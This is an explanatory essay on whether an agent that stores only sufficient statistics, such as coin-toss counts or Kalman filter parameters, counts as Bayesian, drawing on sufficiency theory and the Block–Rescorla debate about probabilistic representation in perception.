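# Must an agent's memory be a probability distribution to count as Bayesian?

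## What it means for a memory to summarise evidence

A Bayesian agent holds degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. In the textbook picture, these beliefs form a probability distribution, with a number for every possibility. But real memories are finite, and an agent may store something far smaller from which one could compute the distribution. Whether that agent counts as Bayesian depends on whether the term requires storing the distribution itself or only enough information to compute it.

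Two agents watch the same coin without knowing its bias, meaning its chance of landing heads on any toss. The first agent stores a curve over every bias from 0 to 1, and the curve's height at each point shows how probable that bias is given the tosses so far. The second stores only a count of heads and a count of tails. To calculate the chance of heads on the next toss, the first agent averages the possible biases, weighted by the curve. The second adds one to the number of heads and divides by the number of tosses plus two. Their answers agree after every sequence of tosses, so nobody could tell the agents apart by betting against them.

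The first agent is clearly Bayesian. The second uses no probabilities until someone asks it for a prediction. Whether it is also Bayesian is partly a mathematical question, and that part is settled.

### Bayes' rule and filtering

Let $\theta$ stand for a hypothesis, such as one particular bias of the coin, and $x$ for the observations so far. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the probability the agent gives to $\theta$ before it sees $x$. The likelihood $p(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability of those observations if $\theta$ is true. The posterior $p(\theta\mid x)$ is the probability of $\theta$ after the agent has taken the observations into account, and Bayes' rule computes it from the other two:

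$$p(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(x\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis $\theta'$ under consideration, and it rescales the results so that they add up to one. (For a continuum of hypotheses, like the biases between 0 and 1, an integral replaces the sum.) The degree of belief in any one proposition, on the scale from 0 to 1, is a credence. To forecast the next observation, the agent averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses and weights each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

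$$p(x_{\text{next}}\mid x)=\sum_{\theta}p(x_{\text{next}}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x)$$

Unlike a coin's bias, much of what an agent has to track changes over time, so yesterday's posterior is slightly out of date even before new evidence comes in. Filtering is Bayesian updating for a changing world. It maintains a belief state, the posterior over the world's present hidden state given everything observed so far. *A Step by Step Mathematical Derivation and Tutorial on Kalman Filters* (2019) describes the aim as quantifying a degree of belief in the current state recursively, so that the agent never has to go back over old data.

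Each round has two steps, and *Hidden Markov Models and the Bayes Filter in Categorical Probability* (2024) gives them for a finite set of states. Let $s_t$ be the hidden state at time $t$, $o_t$ the observation at that time, and $b_t(s_t)$ the probability that the belief state gives to $s_t$. The agent first predicts where the world has moved:

$$\hat b_t(s_t)=\sum_{s_{t-1}}p(s_t\mid s_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}(s_{t-1})$$

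Here $p(s_t\mid s_{t-1})$ is the probability that the world passes from one state to the other in a single step, and $\hat b_t$ is the belief before the agent looks. Then it corrects the prediction with the new observation:

$$b_t(s_t)=\frac{p(o_t\mid s_t)\,\hat b_t(s_t)}{\sum_{s'}p(o_t\mid s')\,\hat b_t(s')}$$

The correction applies Bayes' rule again, with the prediction as the prior and $p(o_t\mid s_t)$, the probability of the observation in each state, as the likelihood. The recursion assumes that the next state depends on the past only through the present state, and that each observation depends only on the state at that time. When the agent also acts, the transition probability depends on its action too.

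Suppose a dealer has a fair coin and a bent one that lands heads three times in four. The dealer is equally likely to start with either, and secretly swaps them between tosses one time in ten. If the first toss lands heads, the agent's probability that the bent coin is in use rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The agent then allows for a swap before the second toss, which lowers the probability to 0.58. If the second toss lands tails, the probability falls to 0.41. If tails had come first and heads second, it would have ended at 0.46, because the later toss is more direct evidence about the current coin.

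### Statistics that lose nothing

An agent has practical reasons to store a summary instead of its raw observations. E. T. Jaynes's textbook chapter *The Ap distribution and rule of succession* (2003) describes an ageing robot that must search its entire archive whenever someone gives it a new question. *The Bayesian Agent* (2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so even specifying what the agent should do after each one becomes hopeless. The essay sets two conditions for a good compression of the history. It must keep all the information about the world, and the agent must be able to compute it from the previous memory and the newest observation alone.

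Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the object of statistics as "the reduction of data", by which he meant replacing an unwieldy mass of figures with a few quantities that ideally hold all the relevant information. A statistic is any function of the observations, such as their average, the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, or the complete list. On Fisher's definition, a statistic is sufficient when no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the quantity one wants to estimate. Fisher had no Bayesian purpose, and in the same paper he agreed that "inverse probability", the period's name for reasoning from data back to the probability of causes, was a mistake.

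The modern definition makes "adds no information" exact. In the notebook entry *Sufficient Statistics*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi defines a statistic $T(x)$ as sufficient for $\theta$ if the probability distribution of the full data given $T(x)$ is the same for every value of $\theta$. The remaining variation in the data is then noise as far as $\theta$ is concerned. If four tosses of a coin are known to have given three heads, the single tail is equally likely to have come first, second, third or last, whatever the coin's bias. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) uses a Bayesian definition, in which $T$ is sufficient if, for any prior, an agent that sees only $T(x)$ reaches the same posterior as an agent that sees all the data.

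A quick way to recognise a sufficient statistic is the factorisation criterion. $T$ is sufficient for $\theta$ exactly when the likelihood splits into two factors,

$$p(x\mid\theta)=g(T(x),\theta)\,h(x),$$

where $g$ involves the data only through $T(x)$, and $h$ does not involve $\theta$. For a sequence of tosses with $k$ heads and $m$ tails the likelihood is $\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{m}$. The order of the tosses appears nowhere in it. So the pair $(k,m)$ is sufficient, with $h(x)=1$.

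Put the factorised likelihood into Bayes' rule and $h(x)$ appears in every term, above and below the line, so it cancels:

$$p(\theta\mid x)=\frac{g(T(x),\theta)\,h(x)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}g(T(x),\theta')\,h(x)\,p(\theta')}=\frac{g(T(x),\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}g(T(x),\theta')\,p(\theta')}$$

The posterior depends on the data $x$ only through the sufficient statistic $T(x)$. An agent that stores $T(x)$, the prior and the likelihood can therefore recover the whole posterior whenever it needs it.

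A sufficient statistic may still include unnecessary information. The complete list of observations, for example, is always sufficient but saves no space. A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from any other sufficient statistic, so nothing more can be removed from it without losing sufficiency. It is unique only up to relabelling. For coin tosses, the numbers of heads and tails hold the same information as the numbers of heads and total tosses.

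The posterior is itself a minimal sufficient statistic. Bhaduri, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Conditioning on posterior samples for flexible frequentist goodness-of-fit testing*, state this as a standard result for any prior that is positive on every hypothesis. It takes only two steps to see why. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x\mid\theta)=\frac{p(\theta\mid x)}{p(\theta)}\;p(x),$$

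and this is already a factorisation. The first factor involves the data only through the posterior, and the second, the overall probability of the data, does not involve $\theta$. So the posterior is sufficient. It is also minimal, because the cancellation above allows anyone who has some other sufficient statistic to compute the posterior from it.

The condition on the prior matters because an agent that starts out certain the coin is fair never changes its posterior, so nobody could learn anything about the tosses by inspecting it. *Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (2025) handles such cases with a weaker notion, Bayes sufficiency for a specified prior, and proves that the posterior is always minimal in that sense. The certain agent's belief summarises everything relevant under its own prior, but it is useless to anyone whose prior allows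 for a biased coin.

If the prior is positive everywhere, the two coin-watchers' memories, the curve and the pair of counts, are both minimal sufficient statistics for the bias, and one can compute either from the other given the prior. If someone misread a toss, the counting agent subtracts one from the wrong count and adds one to the right one. The curve agent can make the same correction by dividing out the old likelihood and multiplying in the new. The two memories contain the same information, so any difference in how Bayesian the agents are has to come from something other than the information they store.

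A summary of evidence is sufficient only for a particular question and a particular range of hypotheses. The counts of heads and tails are sufficient for inferring the bias of an ordinary coin, but they do not settle whether the first toss was heads. They are also not sufficient for inferring which coin lies on the dealer's table, since one head and one tail led to 0.41 in one order and 0.46 in the other. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, describe a machine that keeps only the difference between the two counts. This difference is sufficient if the coin's chance of heads can only be 3/4 or 1/4. After $k$ heads and $m$ tails, the likelihood of the first hypothesis divided by that of the second is $3^{k-m}$, so three heads and one tail favour the first by nine to one, and so do twelve heads and ten tails. If the chance of heads can be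 anything between 0 and 1, the difference is no longer sufficient.

When a hidden state changes, the natural summary of the evidence is the belief state. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits Åström (1965) with the result that an agent in such a world can choose its actions using only the belief state. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) notes that some problems allow a simpler summary. Other problems allow no small summary.

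### The same counts under two priors

The coin example needs a prior over biases, and the convenient choice is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive shape numbers $a$ and $b$. The height of the curve at $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Multiplying by the likelihood of $k$ heads and $m$ tails just adds to the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta curve:

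$$\text{Beta}(a,b)\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Beta}(a+k,\;b+m),\qquad p(\text{heads next})=\frac{a+k}{a+b+k+m}$$

The Beta(1,1) prior is flat, giving every bias the same density. After three heads and one tail, the posterior is Beta(4,2), with density $20\,\theta^3(1-\theta)$, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 4/6, or about 0.67. The counting agent gets the same answer by adding one to the heads and two to the total, which is the formula for a Beta($a$, $b$) prior with $a=b=1$. This method generalises Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has occurred $m$ times in a row has probability $(m+1)/(m+2)$ of occurring again. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the history of Laplace's rule.

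A second agent already thinks the coin is roughly fair and starts with a Beta(10,10) prior. The same three heads and one tail give Beta(13,11), so its probability of heads on the next toss is 13/24, or about 0.54. Both agents store the counts 3 and 1, but they forecast differently because they use different rules to turn those counts into a forecast. The prior is part of the rule, so an observer who sees only the stored counts cannot tell what the agent expects.

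A commenter on *The Bayesian Agent* made the same point with jellybeans. Someone draws three beans from a bowl, and all three are red. Whether this memory raises, lowers or doesn't change the chance that the next bean is red depends on what the person already knew about the bowl. If it began with ten red and ten white beans, the chance falls to 7/17. If a fair coin toss decided each bean's colour, the chance stays at 1/2. If the proportion of red beans is entirely unknown, it rises to 4/5.

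Virgo and colleagues also describe a counting machine for a coin, whose two counters can hold any whole numbers from 1 upwards. They read the state $(i,j)$ as the curve Beta$(i,j)$, so adding one to the first counter on seeing heads is an exact Bayesian update. An engineer can set the prior by choosing where the counters start. Starting at $(1,1)$ gives the machine a flat prior, while starting at $(10,10)$ gives it a Beta$(10,10)$ prior, as though it had already seen nine heads and nine tails. The prior is then mixed in with the evidence in memory. A state of $(13,11)$ could be a strong prior plus four tosses or a flat prior plus twenty-two, and the predictions are the same either way.

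In *Three Ways to Give a Probability Assignment a Memory*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms suggests that a system could "keep a diary". It leaves its original prior unchanged, records what it learns, and computes a current probability only when it needs one. In general the diary grows without limit, but for coin tosses the system need only record the family of priors, the prior's parameters and the current pair of counts. This is the counting agent with its prior stored alongside the counts. Skyrms sees one advantage in how easily the system can correct an error, by deleting the faulty entry.

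We can also ask where the rest of the agent's knowledge is located. The filtering recursion uses transition and observation probabilities, but a reader of *The Bayesian Agent* objected that the agent in the essay has access only to its observations. The essay's author replied that the designer uses those probabilities to build the update rule, and that the agent need not be "aware" of them. In the author's example of a Mars rover, engineers know the planet's gravity in advance and build that knowledge into the hardware and software, while the rover has to measure the wind and keep the result in memory. I think this reply is right, but it means that even a memory that summarises the evidence perfectly is only part of a Bayesian agent, and somebody looking for the agent's beliefs has to examine the rest of the system too.

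### Three things "Bayesian" can describe

"Bayesian" can describe an agent's behaviour, such as its forecasts, bets and choices. It can also describe how the agent's memory changes, if each new observation updates the memory in a way that matches Bayes' rule, or what the memory represents, if something in it stands for a probability. The curve agent is Bayesian in all three senses, so the differences between them are easy to miss.

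They come apart in simple machines. Imagine an agent that must only name the likelier side of the coin. It starts from the flat prior's indifference, stores the difference between heads and tails, and calls heads whenever the difference is positive. Its calls always match those of the curve agent. But three heads and one tail leave it in the same state as twelve heads and ten tails, where the curve agent's probabilities are 4/6 and 13/24, so nobody could recover the curve from its memory. Its behaviour is Bayesian for that narrow task. Offer it bets at odds other than even and the match breaks down. (Under the two-bias hypothesis above, the very same memory would fix the whole posterior, so even this verdict is relative to a model.)

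The opposite case is an agent that updates a curve perfectly after every toss but then bets at random. Its states change as they should, and on most accounts they represent probabilities, but it does not bet as a Bayesian would.

Representation is harder to pin down than the other two. Consider a third coin-watcher that stores the number of tosses so far, $n$, and a running figure $r$, which starts at 1/2. After each toss it moves $r$ a fraction $1/(n+3)$ of the way towards 1 for heads or 0 for tails, then adds 1 to $n$. Three heads take $r$ through 2/3 and 3/4 to 4/5, and a tail brings it back to 4/6. At every step, $r$ exactly equals the flat-prior forecast. An engineer might describe the device as an averager with a shrinking step size and never mention a prior or a hypothesis. The arithmetic is equally consistent with calling $r$ the agent's credence that the next toss will land heads,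 and working out the full curve from $r$ and $n$.

Even a stored posterior need not be anybody's belief. Bhaduri and colleagues draw samples from a posterior to summarise data, and use them to test whether a statistical model fits. Their guarantees do not assume that the prior is right, and they call the method purely frequentist, meaning that it relies on how often a procedure errs over repeated samples, not on degrees of belief. They use the same mathematical object that the curve agent stores, but only as a compact description of a data set. Whether a memory is a belief must therefore depend on more than its mathematical form, perhaps on how the rest of the system uses it, or perhaps only on how an observer chooses to read it.

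Four views of what being Bayesian requires follow from the weight one gives to each of these senses, and the counting agent passes all but the strictest:

- An agent is Bayesian only if its memory is an explicit representation, with parts that stand for the probabilities themselves.
- An implicit encoding will do, in which parameters, counts or a tendency to produce samples fix the probabilities without listing them.
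- It is enough that a consistent interpretation map exists, a function that assigns a belief to each internal state so that the beliefs follow Bayes' rule as the states change.
- Behaviour alone decides the matter, and an agent whose inputs and outputs match a Bayesian model is as-if Bayesian whatever happens inside it.

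## The view that a Bayesian agent must represent probabilities

The strictest of the four views is attractive because, if being Bayesian means having degrees of belief and revising them, something inside a Bayesian agent ought to be those degrees of belief. The philosopher Ned Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, describes what this would look like in vision. A probabilistic representation attributes a property to a place with a certain probability, for instance redness over there with probability 0.7. In the most straightforward kind of Bayesian perception, the visual system would contain such representations of the priors and likelihoods, along with some process that amounts to multiplying them. After three heads and one tail, the counting agent has a 3 and a 1 in memory and nothing like these representations.

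### What a stored posterior is good for

The practical case for storing probabilities is that an agent can read answers from them directly and update them on more kinds of evidence. After those four tosses, the curve agent can see from its memory that the coin's bias has about a 25% chance of lying between 0.4 and 0.6, which is the area under the curve between those points. It can also take in evidence that isn't a toss. Suppose a worker at the mint truthfully tells it that no coin from this batch has a bias above 0.7. The curve agent deletes the part of the curve beyond 0.7 and rescales the rest, and its forecast of heads drops from 0.67 to 0.53. No pair of counts can record this news, so the counting agent would have to store it separately and adopt a new formula for its forecasts.

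An agent can also use a stored posterior for goals it didn't have when it gathered the evidence. Colombo and Seriès explain in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012) that Bayes' rule does not determine which single answer an agent should give. The agent also needs a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each possible error. If the penalty is the square of the error, the curve agent's best estimate of the bias is 0.67, the mean of its curve. If only a near-exact answer is rewarded, the best estimate is the peak, 0.75. If guessing too high is penalised three times as heavily as guessing too low by the same amount, it is 0.55. The curve agent can switch between these estimates without new evidence, whereas a device that had only learnt to output 0.67 in this situation would have to start learning again.

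The counting agent can do most of this too, provided it has the prior and can do the arithmetic, because its counts determine the same curve. The exception is the mint worker's news. Counts are sufficient for the kind of evidence their designer expected, but a curve can also be updated on evidence nobody planned for. The curve's advantage is therefore its flexibility, but storing it takes a lot of memory.

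The other part of the case is realism about Bayesian models in psychology, which the philosopher Michael Rescorla defends in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024). A realist holds that when such a model explains people's behaviour well, we have good reason to think the mind contains states and transitions roughly like those in the model. On this reading, sensory input, a prior and a likelihood cause a posterior, which causes a percept or a movement. An instrumentalist treats the model only as a device for predicting outputs from inputs.

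One of Rescorla's main examples is dead reckoning, in which people keep track of their position from their own motion and often travel past their target. The Bayesian explanation is that their navigation system has a prior favouring slow speeds, so it underestimates how far they have come. This explanation works only if something in the system represents speed. The same mathematical curve could also describe beliefs about size or distance, so on Rescorla's account a stored distribution is a belief only if it is about something.

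### From a sufficient memory to a stored belief

The LessWrong essay *The Bayesian Agent* reaches stored probabilities by another route, through the mathematics of compression. Its author imagines a range of agents. At one extreme is something like a rock, whose state changes without regard to what it could have observed. At the other is an agent that keeps everything its observations reveal about the world. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no function of the observations can add information about the world, so the best any memory can do is lose none. The belief state $B_t$, as a minimal sufficient statistic for the present state of the world, loses none and holds nothing superfluous. So the author asks why the memory $M_t$ should not represent exactly that:

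$$M_t=B_t$$

Standard reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, makes no distinction between the two, according to the essay.

As design advice this is sensible, but minimal sufficient statistics are unique only up to relabelling, so the premises do not single out this memory. Take any function $f$ that gives each belief state a label of its own, so that $f^{-1}$ recovers the belief from the label. Let $U$ be the filtering step that turns an old belief and a new observation into a new belief. An agent can then store $M_t=f(B_t)$ and update it by the rule

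$$M_{t+1}=f\big(U(f^{-1}(M_t),\,o_{t+1})\big).$$

This memory meets every condition in the essay, whatever $f$ is.

In the game with the dealer's two coins, the agent's probability for the bent coin was 0.60 after a first toss of heads. An engineer could instead store the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.60/0.40)$, or about 0.41. In this format a head always adds 0.41 and a tail always subtracts 0.69, so learning from a toss is just addition. Allowing for a swap is harder. An agent that stores the probability $b$ only has to replace it with $0.1+0.8b$, which takes 0.60 to 0.58, but the matching formula for log-odds is much more complicated. An engineer could even store the digits of the probability in reverse, with 0.5800 as 0.0085.

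So the essay's argument establishes what the memory must contain, but not its format. Concluding that the memory's parts stand for probabilities requires a further premise about how the memory is used. That premise might be that other parts of the agent treat the stored number as a probability, or that the agent often needs a calculation that takes little compute in that format.

Even minimality can be traded for speed. A commenter on the essay pointed out that lossless compression programs often stop short of maximum compression, because removing the last redundancy is slow and users need quick access to particular items. A finite memory also cannot list all the probabilities for a continuous quantity, since there are infinitely many intervals and each needs a number. Rescorla makes this point about brains, but it applies equally to the curve agent. Any real version of that agent must store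 either a finite set of heights, which only approximates the curve, or the numbers in a formula for the curve. The formula for a Beta curve needs two numbers, which the counting agent has.

### Pea plants and perception

Block and Rescorla both think the important question is whether a system really has internal states that assign probabilities. They disagree about whether the evidence shows that human perception has them.

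Block observes that seeing does not feel probabilistic. Cells in the visual cortex that respond most to a vertical grid also respond substantially to grids tilted by up to 30 degrees, which suggests that the brain considers several hypotheses about orientation. Yet a vertical grid viewed straight on does not look at all tilted. Block's explanation is that rival patterns of neural activity compete, suppressing one another or merging until one remains, and only that one reaches consciousness. Theorists can describe this competition in terms of probability, but they can describe a wrestling match the same way. The stronger wrestler will probably win, although nothing in the match represents a probability.

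Block reads some of the most direct evidence for the opposing view in the same way. Van Bergen and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged the orientation of grids, and derived a measure of uncertainty from activity in the visual cortex. When this measure was high, people's judgements varied more and showed a standing bias more strongly. The researchers took this as strong support for probabilistic models of perception. Block replies that the measure could equally well reflect the amount of competition. But if a quantity rises and falls with uncertainty and the visual system adjusts to it, it may represent uncertainty even if it is also a measure of competition. Block concedes that it could count as an implicit representation, but he resists calling it an explicit one.

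Block's broader argument is about evolution. In a passage from a 2023 book that Rescorla quotes, he grants that behaving as Bayesian norms require is enormously valuable to an organism. But he argues that natural selection favours the behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it, so the mechanism need not contain the priors and posteriors that a theorist would use to describe it.

Block's example of such behaviour comes from pea plants. In *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016), Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, but the level was constant in one and variable in the other. The experiment tested risk sensitivity theory, which biologists had until then applied to animals. The theory predicts that an organism will favour a variable supply when the average is too low for it to thrive, because a variable supply at least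 offers a chance of getting enough. When the average is high, it will favour a constant supply, which is safer. The plants behaved as predicted. According to Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016), they grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 or higher.

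Pea plants have no nervous system, and Block concludes that an organism can be sensitive to uncertainty without representing anything. Dener and colleagues add a caveat that supports his argument, suggesting that some of the effect may come from plants' non-linear response to nitrogen, through mechanisms that did not necessarily evolve to cope with variation.

A made-up example shows how simple a mechanism for this might be. Suppose a root grows by 0, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 10 units at nutrient levels of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the level alternates between 0 and 4, the root grows by 2 units on average, compared with 1 at a constant level of 2. If the level alternates between 6 and 10, it grows by 8.5 units on average, compared with 9 at a constant level of 8. The root therefore grows more in the variable pot when nutrients are scarce and more in the constant pot when they are plentiful. This switch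 comes entirely from the S-shape of the response, and the root doesn't need to keep track of how much the level varies.

Rescorla agrees that the plants have no credences, but denies that this casts doubt on Bayesian psychology. Each pot has an objective probability distribution, which is how often each nutrient level occurs. Root growth is sensitive to that distribution, but being sensitive to an objective probability is different from having a subjective one. Rescorla notes that an engineer could build a machine whose output depends on how often a bent coin lands heads, and there would be no reason to credit the machine with beliefs. The counting agent closely resembles this machine. By this standard, its counts do not show that it has credences, even though its forecasts are perfectly Bayesian.

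Rescorla thinks we are justified in attributing credences to a system when they help explain what it does. The law of inertia already explains why a lectern stays put, so it doesn't help to add that the lectern is certain it occupies the best spot in the universe, an example he adapts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Nobody has explained the behavior of pea plants any better by attributing beliefs to them. Dener and colleagues proposed no prior or likelihood for root growth, so there is no Bayesian model of the plants to assess.

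The dead reckoning model explains much more. Its slow-speed prior accounts for why people overshoot, and why they overshoot more when they have poorer visual information about their motion, since weaker evidence leaves the prior with more influence. The model also explains why they undershoot targets that are relatively far away. Another model gives a single explanation for a variety of motion illusions, and both models' predictions closely match the measurements. Rescorla takes such success as a reason to believe in what a model posits, just as similar success in physics is a reason to believe in subatomic particles. He accepts that evolution could have produced a mere simulation of Bayesian inference, but he sees no reason why it should have favoured one.

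### How much a successful model shows

Colombo and Seriès draw a more cautious lesson from one of the most widely cited successes. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked people which of two ridges was taller. Their subjects sometimes only touched the ridges, sometimes only saw them and sometimes did both, and the experimenters varied how noisy the visual information was. If the errors of sight and touch are independent and bell-shaped, and the prior is flat, the best combined estimate is

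$$\hat s=\frac{\sigma_T^2\,V+\sigma_V^2\,T}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2},$$

where $V$ and $T$ are the estimates from vision and touch, and $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are their variances, which measure how unreliable they are. With a variance of 1 for vision and 4 for touch, vision gets 80% of the weight. The combined variance is 0.8, lower than that of either sense alone. Ernst and Banks measured the variance of each sense separately, used the formula to predict performance with both, and found a close match.

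Some neuroscientists concluded from results like this that neurons represent probability distributions and combine them by Bayes' rule. Colombo and Seriès object that Ernst and Banks based their model on general considerations about information, without data about mechanisms in the brain. Other methods, such as regression or a look-up table, can produce estimates without representing probabilities. *How does Bayesian reverse-engineering work?* (Zednik and Jäkel, 2014) makes a similar objection. Any system that adds the two estimates with the right weights will perform as well as a Bayesian one, however it got the weights.

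Colombo and Seriès therefore recommend instrumentalism, but only for now. They would accept that the brain is a Bayesian machine to the extent that Bayesian models predict both people's performance and features of the underlying neural mechanisms. Zednik and Jäkel defend a third attitude, which they call pragmatic. On their view, a good Bayesian model helps researchers think of algorithms to test, and the algorithm that does best may look nothing like Bayes' rule. Their example is how people sort objects into categories. Researchers have proposed three algorithms that approximate the Bayesian answer to this problem, none of which stores the full set of hypotheses with their probabilities.

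Rescorla also argues from cases where people's judgements change with their surroundings. For example, exposure to unusual lighting changes how people perceive shapes, and estimates of distance drift towards the average of the distances people have recently experienced. A realist can explain these changes by saying that the prior has shifted to match the new conditions. Block was unpersuaded, because whatever simulates the effect of a prior might also simulate the effect of changing it. Rescorla replies that a possibility is not yet a competing explanation. One obvious candidate, learning from reward, fits badly with a 2011 dead reckoning experiment by Petzschner and Glasauer, in which people's estimates drifted even though they got no feedback after a few practice trials.

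But learning from reward isn't the only alternative. Imagine a device that keeps a running average of recent distances and moves every new estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards it. Its estimates would drift in the same direction, with no feedback and no obvious need for credences. A Bayesian with bell-shaped uncertainty combines a measurement $x$ with the prior's mean $\mu$ as follows:

$$\hat s=w\,x+(1-w)\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

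Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the prior and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the measurement. If neither variance changes, the device can match the Bayesian exactly. If the distances become more varied or the senses less reliable, only the Bayesian changes $w$. A drift towards the average is therefore weak evidence for a prior, and a suitable change in $w$ is much better evidence. Transfer experiments similarly alter one part of a task to see whether people recombine what they already know.

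Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, dispute the premise that Bayesian models explain better than their rivals. They argue that the Bayesian approach to uncertainty in the mind is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than the alternatives. Rescorla answers critics in general by asking for a specific non-Bayesian model that explains as much as, for example, the dead reckoning model, and he finds none in the literature. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, and a good enough rival model of a task would weaken the case for credences in that task.

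Another problem is that exact Bayesian inference is too demanding for any brain except in simple cases, so realists usually claim only that the mind approximates it. Block asks how approximating inference differs from behaving roughly as if the mind were doing Bayesian inference. Levy (2023) makes a related point in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* In one model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall, the mind runs only one or a few random simulations. A physicist would run vastly more, and the large number is what brings the method close to the right answer.

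People in such experiments sometimes judge "the tower will fall and the red bricks will land in front of the blue ones" more probable than "the tower will fall", which violates the laws of probability. Levy concludes that a model can use an approximation method even if the mind does not approximate Bayesian inference. Anyone who holds that a Bayesian agent must represent probabilities therefore has to decide how far the agent's states can depart from the laws of probability and still count as credences.

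### Realism without an explicit list

Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, argue that much of this debate conflates two distinctions. The first is between black-box models, which describe only the relation between inputs and outputs, and mechanistic models, which also describe the processes in between. The second is between realism, which takes a model as a description of something real, and instrumentalism, which does not. All four combinations are possible. For example, biologists explain why some cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years by noting that such cycles rarely coincide with those of other species. One can take that explanation as literally true even though it leaves out the insects' physiology. Conversely, a scientist might build a detailed model of priors in neurons and regard the talk of neural representation as a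 convenient fiction.

Williams and Drayson trace the confusion to three assumptions. Some philosophers assume that only mechanisms explain. Others misunderstand David Marr's levels of analysis, which separate the function an information-processing system computes from the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs it. They assume that a description of the function alone must be a mere tool. The third assumption is that realism requires the brain to encode priors and likelihoods explicitly. Williams and Drayson reject all three. On their view, it can be an objective fact that the counting agent computes the forecast of a Bayesian with a flat prior, whatever its memory looks like.

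The third assumption matters most for the dispute between Block and Rescorla. In 2018, Block described Rescorla as holding that perceptual systems represent priors explicitly. Rescorla's own view is that priors and posteriors must be real states that come between input and output, but that the brain may encode them in any way, for example through a few parameters or a tendency to produce random samples. So Block can be right that the visual system contains no explicit lists of probabilities without refuting Rescorla's realism. Although Rescorla is one of the firmest defenders of real credences, his view doesn't support excluding the counting agent merely because its memory contains no probabilities.

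Cognitive scientists are often unclear about which stance they take. In a 2026 study, researchers collected 6,941 quotations that made claims about Bayesian inference as an explanation of behaviour, thought or the brain. The quotations came from 211 peer-reviewed articles, which the researchers found by starting with 50 database results and following citations. An expert first labelled 250 quotations by hand as a benchmark. Three large language models then used a written guide to score the quotations for realism and instrumentalism. Based on the average scores, 160 articles (75.8%) leaned instrumentalist, 39 leaned realist and 12 were mixed.

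Only about a third of the variation in scores was between articles. The rest was between quotations from the same article, and individual papers often mixed realist and instrumentalist language. The models' agreement with the expert on the categories was moderate to good, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. Counting how scientists write also cannot show which stance is right. Articles on perception and movement leaned more towards realism than articles on higher-level thought, and the year of publication made no reliable difference.

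## The view that probabilities can be stored in an indirect code

Rescorla's realism allows credences to be real internal states even if nothing in the system lists them. The case for this middle view starts from the problem that the strict view would require impossibly long lists.

### Harman's counting problem

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman objected that people cannot store every probability they might need. To be ready for new evidence, they would need a probability for each proposition in combination with every piece of evidence that might turn up, and there are far too many combinations.

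Thomas Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* gives the example of a room that may or may not contain a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink and a stove. There are 32 possible rooms, and a full distribution gives each of them a probability. Because the probabilities add up to one, 31 numbers are enough. In general, a full distribution over $n$ yes-or-no facts needs $2^n-1$ numbers. Ten facts need 1,023, twenty need more than a million, and forty need more than a trillion.

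People can also answer conditional questions, such as how likely a stove is if the room has a sink. Icard counts 80 of these for the five objects. The answers all follow from the 31 numbers, but with a longer list of objects, each answer would require adding up a huge number of entries.

Harman concluded that everyday degrees of belief "are and have to be implicit rather than explicit". This might work by storing a few numbers that determine the rest. If the five objects turned up independently of one another, for example, five numbers would determine the other 26. Objects in real rooms are not fully independent, but they do follow regular patterns. A compact code saves memory by relying on those patterns, so it cannot express every possible distribution.

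### A bell curve in two numbers

A parametric code stores a few numbers that specify one distribution from a known family. For a bell curve, the numbers are the mean and the variance. The Kalman filter, a standard tool in engineering, uses this code when all the uncertainty is bell-shaped and the quantities change linearly.

Suppose a robot in a corridor believes it is 10 metres from the door, with a variance of 3. It drives forward 5 metres, and wheel slip adds 1 to the variance. Its prediction is now 15 metres with a variance of 4. Then a sensor with a variance of 1 gives a reading of 18 metres. The filter moves the mean part of the way towards the reading, by a fraction $K$ that depends on the two variances:

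$$K=\frac{4}{4+1}=0.8,\qquad m=15+0.8\,(18-15)=17.4,\qquad v=(1-0.8)\times4=0.8$$

The new belief is a bell curve with mean 17.4 and variance 0.8. It implies, for example, a 25% chance that the robot is more than 18 metres from the door. That figure isn't stored in memory, but the two stored numbers determine it, along with the probability of every other claim about the robot's position.

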